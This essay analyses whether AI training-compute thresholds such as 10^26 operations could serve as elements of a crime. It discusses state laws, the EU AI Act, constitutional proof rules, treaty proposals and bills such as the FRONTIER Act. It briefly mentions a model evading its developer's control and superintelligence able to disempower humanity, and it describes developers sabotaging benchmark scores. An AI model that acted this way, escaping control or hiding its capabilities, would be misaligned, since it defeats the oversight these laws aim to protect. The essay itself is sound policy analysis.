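# Training-compute thresholds as elements of a criminal offence

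## Compute thresholds and the elements of a crime

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which training an artificial intelligence model brings its developer under that law. American states have settled on 10^26 operations and the European Union on 10^25. Legislatures have so far used these thresholds as regulatory triggers, which are facts that subject a developer to duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents but are not elements of any crime.

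A legislature could go further and make it a crime, for instance, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. A prosecutor would then have to prove to a jury that the training exceeded that figure, with much stronger evidence than a regulator needs. Few writers have directly addressed the use of compute thresholds in criminal offences, so most analysis has to combine technical writing on the thresholds with general criminal law on what a prosecutor must prove.

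### What the number measures

During training, a computer repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. This is all arithmetic, and each addition or multiplication is called an operation, or FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). A model's training compute, or simply compute, is the total number of operations used to train it. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second without a break, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26 of them, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

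Compute in this sense is a total number of operations, while speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse because governments have used both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as *Beyond Training* (2026) records. The order also covered companies that rent out large computing clusters, using a speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

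The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the state's frontier AI bill, confuses total operations with operations per second. It describes the threshold in an earlier bill as 10^26 "floating-point operations per second". A million current AI chips together would be at least a thousand times too slow to reach that speed. The error is harmless in a committee analysis, but if a statute defined an offence this way, nobody could commit it.

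Lawmakers care about compute because it is a proxy for what a model can do, which is harder to measure. The committee's staff reasoned that AI has advanced mostly through "scaling", or putting more resources into training, so the most advanced models at any given time are generally those that took the most computation to train. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, points to the link between training compute and scores on standard tests. Compute is also practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

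Training compute is a loose proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a threshold assumes that someone can reliably measure or report the total, that the figure separates riskier systems from less risky ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. California's legislators partly conceded the point in their law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a threshold set too broadly subjects fairly harmless models to needless regulation. *Beyond Training* calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" for models that might be highly capable. A pre-screen can tolerate some mistakes because someone looks more closely afterwards. In a criminal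 case, that closer look happens at the trial, where the figure has to withstand scrutiny.

Epoch AI estimated that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections extrapolate trends in spending and hardware, and they cover only publicly known models. Epoch AI has also counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at or above the lower European threshold of 10^25 operations.

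### Enacted thresholds and their penalties

Three American states have put a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that December, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Illinois followed in July 2026. Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with shared scope and definitions, and notes that Illinois also requires outside audits.

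Under the shared definition, a "frontier model" is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties that follow are mostly about information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus with the published safety framework at its core.

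Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Article 101 sets the fines for providers that fail to comply.

| Law | Compute line | Sanction | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | None |
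| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in effect from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (in effect from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | The same amounts as New York | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25, as a presumption | Administrative fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

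None of the four carries a criminal penalty. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only in a civil action. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's print of the amendment, also relies on civil actions by the Attorney General, while a state office handles the daily fines. In Illinois, the signed Act sets civil penalties that only the Attorney General can enforce, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), observes that Illinois legislators generally took the more robust version where California and New York differed, but even they provided only for civil penalties. In California, by contrast, late amendments had cut SB 53's top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according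 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A developer can cross the compute threshold without breaking any of these laws. The state laws penalize what it does or fails to do afterwards, such as publishing nothing, making a false statement, failing to report an accident or ignoring its own safety framework. The main civil penalties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

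One provision in New York and Illinois looks more like a licensing offence. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets the penalty at $1,000 a day, as New York does. If a legislature replaced that sum with a prison term and changed nothing else, the 10^26 compute threshold in the definition would become an element of a crime.

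### What a prosecutor has to prove

An element is a fact that the prosecution must prove for a conviction. The elements of burglary, in its traditional English form, were that the defendant broke into and entered someone else's dwelling at night, intending to commit a serious crime inside. A prosecutor who proved everything except the intention had not proved burglary.

The intention in that example is a mental element, the state of mind that an offence requires. Other offences may require knowledge, recklessness (going ahead despite a known risk) or negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). If an offence requires no mental element for one of its elements, liability for that element is strict. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so a driver who honestly misread the speedometer is still guilty. One offence can also mix the two, for example by requiring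 that a developer knew it had no licence while leaving liability strict as to the number of operations. The prosecution would then not have to prove what the developer knew or believed about that number, but it would still have to prove the number itself to the usual standard.

The US Constitution governs how strong that proof must be. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a twelve-year-old boy accused of taking $112 from a woman's purse. The New York judge applied a state law that let him decide on a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not have proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that due process protects an accused person against conviction except on proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute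 the crime", and it applied the same rule to a child facing confinement for an act that would be a crime if an adult had done it.

Legislatures could get around this requirement by defining a crime with few elements and letting the judge find the remaining facts at sentencing, on the lower standard of proof. The Supreme Court barred much of this practice in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). Charles Apprendi had fired shots into the home of a Black family and pleaded guilty to a firearms offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The judge then found it more likely than not that he had acted out of racial bias, which raised the maximum to twenty years under a separate statute, and sentenced him to twelve. The Court held that the prosecution must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises the maximum sentence, whatever label the legislature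 gives that fact.

Neither case had anything to do with computers, but the application to a compute figure is fairly direct. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to train a model above 10^26 operations without a licence. The figure is then necessary to the crime, and *Winship* governs it. Suppose instead that the statute punishes all unlicensed training with up to one year in prison and raises the maximum to ten years above 10^26. The figure is now a sentencing fact in the *Apprendi* sense, and the jury has to find it all the same. (A defendant can waive the jury or plead guilty, but the government cannot take the question away from the jury on its own.)

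A compute threshold can also become an element of a crime through a definition. SB 53 forbids a "frontier developer" to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the definition of "frontier developer" depends on the 10^26 threshold. If California ever made such statements a crime and kept the definition, the prosecution would presumably have to prove a training total even though the case was about lying. California's definition also covers someone who has started training and "intends to use" that much compute. New York's definition has the same words, but the Illinois Senate's text does not. In California and New York, evidence of a company's plans might therefore partly substitute for a final count, which could matter a good deal if the authorities stepped in before training had finished.

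### One model before a regulator and before a jury

Suppose a company called Northmoor has revenue of over $500 million and trains a model using 1.05 × 10^26 operations, 5 percent above the American threshold. People outside the company can't observe that total directly, so they have to estimate it, with some error. If the best expert's estimate is 1.05 × 10^26 with a standard error of 0.05 × 10^26, and the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true total exceeds 10^26 is about 84 percent.

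An 84 percent probability is enough for a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes rely on figures that companies report about themselves, so Northmoor would normally calculate its own total, see that it was probably over the threshold, and publish the required documents. If it published nothing and California's Attorney General sued, the state would ordinarily have to show only that the total was more likely than not above the threshold, and 84 percent easily meets that standard. If better records later put the total at 0.98 × 10^26, Northmoor could stop filing. It would have published some documents unnecessarily, and any penalty would be money that a court could order the state to repay.

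European law allows both a model's classification and the compute threshold itself to be revised. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can reject the argument, and the provider can later ask it to reassess. Article 51(3) lets the Commission update the threshold, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. California has asked its Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who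 is covered. The legislators evidently did not regard that question as settled when they chose 10^26 as the threshold, and a disclosure law did not require them to settle it.

In a trial of Northmoor under the imaginary licensing offence, the prosecutor proves that the company trained the model, that it had no licence, and that its managers discussed keeping the project quiet. The prosecutor offers the same expert and the same estimate as evidence of the total compute. The defence calls an expert who thinks the estimate is 5 percent too high. Judges generally refuse to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a percentage, but a roughly one in six chance that the company never crossed the threshold could easily create such a doubt. A jury that has that doubt must acquit, even if every other element is proved. If a former employee produced complete records a year later showing a total of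 1.05 × 10^26, the acquittal would still stand, because the constitutional rule against double jeopardy stops the same government from trying Northmoor again for that offence.

Two things limit this problem. Where the figure only raises the maximum sentence, a jury that doubts it can still convict Northmoor of the basic offence, which has a lower maximum. The problem also matters when the total is close to the threshold. If the total were 5 × 10^26 with the same percentage error, the defence expert's 5 percent would not help, because the prosecution has to prove only that the total exceeded 10^26, not its exact value. The number of real cases like Northmoor's would depend on how many developers train close to the threshold, and a criminal penalty would give them a reason to stay just under it.

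A legislature also could not get around this difficulty by borrowing the European presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Jurors could have taken this to relieve the state of its burden of proving intent. By the same reasoning, an American statute that made dangerous capability an element of the offence could not require a jury to presume it from 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The statute could instead drop capability and make the number of operations the element. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what the model could do, which is much of the appeal of using a numerical threshold in criminal law.

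Legislators can define a crime in this area in three broad ways. They can make it a crime to train above the compute threshold without permission, whatever the developer knew or believed about its total training compute. They can also require the prosecution to prove that the developer knew the total exceeded the threshold, or was at least reckless or negligent about it. Or they can leave the threshold out of the crime, let regulators use it to trigger duties, and punish conduct such as lying to an inspector or defying an order to stop.

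## The case for writing the number into the offence

A legislature that wanted to make the riskiest AI training a crime could forbid unlicensed training above 10^26 operations. Developers could then work out beforehand whether a planned model would exceed the threshold, inspectors could look for violations while training was still going on, and a jury would have to decide only how much computation took place. If the statute instead forbade training a "dangerous" model without a licence, developers would have to guess before starting whether a jury would later consider the model dangerous. At trial, experts would disagree about what the model could do and how much that mattered.

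Hardly anyone has argued for writing a training-compute threshold into a criminal statute. Most of the arguments for thresholds come from people who want treaties or licensing systems, and some apply to criminal law better than others.

### Notice, prevention and the jury's question

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down on this ground a provision of a federal sentencing law that lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A ban on training models that pose a "serious risk" would invite the same challenge, though it might well survive. The Court objected mainly that judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then rate its danger, and it said it did not doubt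 laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A compute threshold therefore gives developers more notice than the Constitution demands. Its supporters can reply that people facing prison deserve the extra notice, especially when nobody can test a model until it has been trained, which is the act the law forbids.

The argument from prevention matters most to people who think an advanced model could kill everyone, because a law that applies only after the harm would be useless to them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They argue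 that governments should set a low limit on training, because nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous abilities and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also think governments can check compliance, because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Criminal law already has preventive offences of this kind, such as keeping explosives without a licence, which is a crime even if nothing explodes.

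Drink-driving law shows how a number can simplify a trial. Without a legal limit, a prosecutor has to persuade the jury that alcohol impaired the driver. Every American state now also makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level at or above a set figure, which is 0.05 percent in Utah and 0.08 percent everywhere else. A jury can therefore convict a driver who was over the limit but driving well. Legislators accepted that result to get a rule that people can understand and courts can apply, and a compute offence would involve a similar trade-off. The evidence for a compute threshold is weaker, however, because researchers have decades of data on how crash risk rises with blood alcohol, while Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can say how danger rises with the number of training operations.

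### Proposals to ban training above a line

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, compares eight proposals for policing international AI agreements. Four of them set a compute threshold above which nobody could lawfully train a model. These are the MIRI plan, a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) that forms part of a "pause button" for AI, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025).

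| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lighter control above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |

The highest of these bans starts at a thousand times the compute of the lowest, and the 10^26 figure in American state law lies between them. Scher and colleagues point out that two openly downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the MIRI plan, people could keep using existing models, but training a new one of that size would be illegal. Under Aguirre's limits, the same project would not need a licence because of its total training compute.

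Miotti also caps the speed of computing clusters at 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre caps it at 10^20. A cluster running at Miotti's cap would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 training limit, while one running at Aguirre's would need a little under four months.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the bans "strict" thresholds, meaning that training above them is forbidden outright and cannot be licensed. They are not referring to strict liability. Their study assesses technical feasibility and does not cover legal obstacles or the response to a violation once inspectors find it. A figure in the table is therefore no evidence that its author wants violators imprisoned, let alone without proof of fault.

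*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is more detailed and uses the same limits of 10^24 and 10^23. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article I obliges each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Article IV obliges each state to ban training above the limits, to do none itself, and to permit none by anyone in its jurisdiction. A state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to a new international agency. States must also report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to the agency before training begins.

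These duties fall on states, and Article IV specifies no mental element and no penalty for the people who do the training. A government could comply by creating a crime, or try to comply by impounding chips or closing data centres. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. Treaty negotiators can start from a guess, but a legislature that copied 10^24 into a criminal code would need a stronger justification for making training a crime at that threshold.

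Under Article II of the same draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Between states, this presumption stops a government from excusing a huge training run by claiming harmless intentions. An American criminal statute could not copy it, because *Sandstrom* would bar an instruction requiring jurors to presume the defendant's aim. The legislature would have to leave the aim out of the offence and forbid the training itself.

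### How high the line can be and still allow early detection

The argument from prevention works only if someone can discover an illegal training run before it ends. How realistic that is depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in "H100 equivalents", a commonly used unit based on an Nvidia chip. They find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres with about 10,000 H100 equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

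The MIRI-linked treaty draft lists an H100's top speed as 990 trillion operations per second. The times below assume that chips run at half that speed during training, the same fraction that Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

| H100 equivalents | Visibility to satellites, without concealment | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
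| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Detectable | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |

A developer that kept its facility small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to commit the offence if the threshold were 10^26, but about three weeks if it were 10^24. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. They expect informers, sales records and intelligence agencies to reveal some of what satellites miss.

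The people who most want prevention also want the threshold that is hardest to police. The treaty draft addresses this by also controlling chips. Article V requires any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, which leaves inspectors plenty of time. A country that made training above 10^24 a crime but did not track chips would have a clear rule but little chance of enforcing it before the model was finished. The threat of prison might still deter large companies, which have many employees who could report them.

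### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, went further than the treaty writers and drafted criminal offences. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a bill offered to Congress as a template. The blogger thezvi went through the bill provision by provision in *RTFB*.

The bill sorted AI systems into tiers. A system whose final training run took less than 10^24 operations started in the "low-concern" tier and faced no restrictions. A system that reached 10^24 was "medium-concern", unless it met the criteria for a higher tier. Its developer then had to register a training plan, including the maximum compute, with a new federal agency and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the developer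 had to stop training and treat it as "high-concern".

Only high-concern systems needed permits. The bill defined these as systems with certain capabilities, such as one "that could pose major security risks", or systems at or very near the frontier of AI development. Compute therefore determined who had to register and test, but most of the crimes depended on the permit requirement, which was based on capability.

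According to thezvi, the felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison and included training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application and ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year. The blogger disliked the incentive this created, since a developer who never applied risked at most a year, while one who went ahead after being refused risked at least ten.

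The two offences would also have required very different proof. If a developer trained after a refusal, the prosecutor could show the jury the agency's letter. A developer who had never applied would have received no letter, so the prosecutor would presumably have to prove that the system belonged in the high-concern tier, which brings back the dispute over danger that a numerical offence avoids. If the misdemeanour had applied to any unpermitted training above a stated compute total, the prosecutor could have proved it without expert evidence about security risks.

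A further misdemeanour covered developers who deliberately sabotaged a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny. The drafters evidently expected some developers to do this, which supports using compute as the measure. A developer can make a finished model look weak in a test, but it cannot reduce the number of operations already used to train it. It can still hide or falsify the records of those operations, so the advantage of compute depends on how well the authorities can reconstruct the total.

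The blogger's broader complaint about the 2024 bill was that officials would score permit applications on vague criteria, including the applicant's reputation. A company could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what would earn approval. Putting a number in the offence would make it clear exactly when developers needed a permit, but the criteria for getting one would still be vague.

A year later the organisation published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, so its main limit was a sum of money, which raises accounting questions. Independent auditors would examine a frontier system before the government issued a permit to deploy it. The announcement of the 2024 bill had listed "Civil + criminal liability measures" among its main provisions, but the 2025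 list had civil liability reform and emergency powers and did not mention crimes. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the organisation called the new bill "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. Evidently, even campaigners who saw the danger that way did not think criminal penalties were worth including in a summary of the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to making the number an element. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee. Most of the bill concerns published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would add an emergency power and make defying it a crime.

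The section would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a "frontier model" after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

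The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order would lapse within 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

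Anyone bound by an order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The criminal clause applies to a person who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of" an order. The maximum sentence is a fine of $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both. The civil penalty could be far more expensive for a large company, so the criminal clause matters mainly because it threatens executives and engineers with prison. The mental element is "willfully", which courts often read as requiring knowledge that the conduct was unlawful.

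The compute threshold is in the definitions, not in the criminal clause itself. The crime is to violate an "emergency order", which means a provisional or final order under section 8. The Secretary can issue one only against a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. Section 2 defines a frontier model much as the state laws do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If Northmoor, the imaginary company from the earlier example, had used only 0.98 × 10^26 operations, the Secretary would have had no power to make the order, and Northmoor would argue that ignoring it was no crime.

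The government could respond by citing section 8(k), which bars anyone from re-examining the validity of a final order in an enforcement action. A developer that objects to the order must instead sue in the federal district court in Washington. If that rule extends to criminal trials, a prosecutor could argue that the compute total concerns the order's validity and is therefore not for the jury to decide.

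The Supreme Court considered a comparable clause in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978). Prosecutors had charged a demolition company with breaking a federal asbestos rule, and the Clean Air Act barred defendants from challenging the validity of an "emission standard" at trial. The Court held that the company could still argue that the rule was not an emission standard. By analogy, Northmoor could probably argue that an order about a smaller model was not an "emergency order" under the Act, and the prosecution would then have to prove the total. This inference rests on one case about a different statute, and a court could distinguish that case.

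Even so, the total would be easier to deal with here than in a licensing offence. Northmoor would have received an order naming its model and could have disputed the figure at the hearing. Anyone who kept training after that could hardly complain of a lack of notice. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, however little compute they used, so the prosecution would need the total only for the original model.

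The bill could do more for prevention. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so if the Secretary tried to stop a run at 0.6 × 10^26, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The drafters probably meant to cover unfinished runs, because their definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. California's "intends to use" wording covers such runs more clearly.

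The definition of a frontier developer also contains a drafting error. It refers to compute specifications in "subsection (l)", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). Readers can infer that it means paragraph 12, which defines a frontier model, because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. A court would probably read it that way, but a defence lawyer would certainly raise the error, and a clause whose advantage is fair notice should make clear where the number is. The officials who run the scheme could later raise the figure, but not lower it, and would have to give 180 days' notice.

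### Attaching the number to existing crimes

A legislature or agency can also give a compute threshold criminal consequences without writing a new crime. California nearly did so in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, whose definition of a covered model relied largely on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Early drafts required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. In most prosecutions under those drafts, the compute total would have determined who had to certify, and the trial would have been about whether the certification was knowingly false. The bill's author removed the perjury provision in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

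Federal export control came closer to making the number an element of an offence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with 10^26 operations or more to the list of controlled exports, under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. It exempted published weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the controlled weights abroad, unless an exception applied.

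Congress had already set the punishment in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. To convict an engineer of sending model weights to a foreign buyer without a licence, prosecutors would ordinarily have had to prove that the weights fell under 4E091, which meant proving that the model's training had reached 10^26 operations. The same model trained with 0.98 × 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the entry. The crime would have been exporting the weights, and anyone could still have trained the model in the United States.

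Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it told enforcement staff not to apply it. The department complained of burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries. It did not say whether prosecutors could prove a training total, and no court had to decide how they would prove one.

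## The case for keeping the number out of the offence

The main objection to a compute offence is that the number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Someone could go to prison for training a harmless model, while someone who built a more dangerous one with less computation would have committed no crime. People who make this objection can still support using a threshold to decide which developers a regulator should examine, but they would define the crime by something else, such as what the model can do, what it produces, or what its developer tells the authorities.

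### Thresholds as a first filter

Much of this argument comes from people who defend compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute the best measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. They compare it with risk estimates, capability tests, parameter counts and "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. But because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they would use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help determine what precautions the model needed. Heim and Koessler advise against using the threshold alone to determine those precautions.

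This argument is about regulation, so applying it to criminal law requires a small inference. If a compute total is too crude a basis for deciding whether a developer must add a safeguard, it also seems too crude for deciding whether the developer should go to prison.

*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by the corporate lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in the online digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, is more critical of thresholds. It too is about regulation. They point out that compute is only one input to a model. Better data and more efficient designs can produce similar abilities with fewer operations, so any threshold will catch some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation, and so release models with faults that more training would have fixed. The threat of prison would give developers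 a stronger incentive to stop there.

A compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and both errors matter more in criminal law. A regulator that wrongly includes a harmless model wastes some of its developer's time and money, whereas a court that convicts the developer publicly condemns someone who may have endangered nobody. The philosopher Douglas Husak argues in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that the state should punish only wrongful conduct, and that many modern offences forbid conduct that would not be wrong if it were legal. An offence defined by a compute threshold has the same problem, because using more than 10^26 operations to train a model is not wrong in itself.

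Regulators can also correct a proxy in individual cases. The European Commission can exempt a model above the AI Act's threshold, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that it can also apply the Act's stricter rules to a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities warrant it. If the number were an element of the offence, a criminal court could not convict a developer who stayed below it, however dangerous the model was. A statute could give developers above the number a defence that their model was harmless, but the court would then have to settle the dispute between experts that the number was meant to avoid.

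Until June 2024, California's SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators then deleted this alternative and added a minimum training cost. The deleted wording would have kept up with better training methods, but a developer would have had to predict its model's test scores to know whether the law applied.

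One American rule already attaches criminal penalties to a compute figure. Since January 2025, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the Treasury Department has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies that involve AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must also notify the department of certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23. The Treasury made the rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor could therefore have to prove how much compute was used to train a system, although the crime would be making the investment. By setting a lower limit for biological data, the Treasury conceded that the same amount of compute can carry different risks.

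Supporters of a compute offence can reply that the proxy argument works much better against an outright ban than against a licensing offence. A ban makes exceeding the number the whole wrong, whereas a licensing law uses the number only to decide who must apply for a licence, and the wrong is avoiding the examination that the licence requires. Similarly, someone who keeps explosives without a licence cannot excuse it by showing that they stored them safely. This reply is convincing when a developer knew it needed a licence and went ahead without one. It is much weaker when a developer miscounted its compute, and it does not justify a sentence suited to someone who nearly caused a catastrophe.

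### Defining the crime by capability

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to ban the dangerous system itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The sponsors' summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely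 to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Defining the offence by a model's capabilities rather than its training compute would outlaw a small but overwhelmingly capable model while leaving a huge but limited one legal. Legislators would not need to revise the law when training became more efficient. It is also easier to explain why someone deserves prison for building a machine that could overthrow humanity than for exceeding a compute threshold.

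Deciding which systems meet the definition is difficult. "Most domains or tasks" depends on how one divides up human thought, and on whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Experts for the prosecution and the defence could each draw up a reasonable list of tasks and reach opposite results. The part about destroying humanity is clearer in principle, but nobody can safely test it directly, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and tests of narrower skills.

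The sponsors changed the definition before they introduced the bill. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while Cappelletti reports that the introduced version covers a system that "exceeds" it. A model that equalled people at most tasks would have been illegal under the first wording but not under the second. The change is large, but it is hard to say which models it affected. If the sponsors had moved a compute threshold instead, anyone with reasonable estimates of models' training compute could have listed the affected ones.

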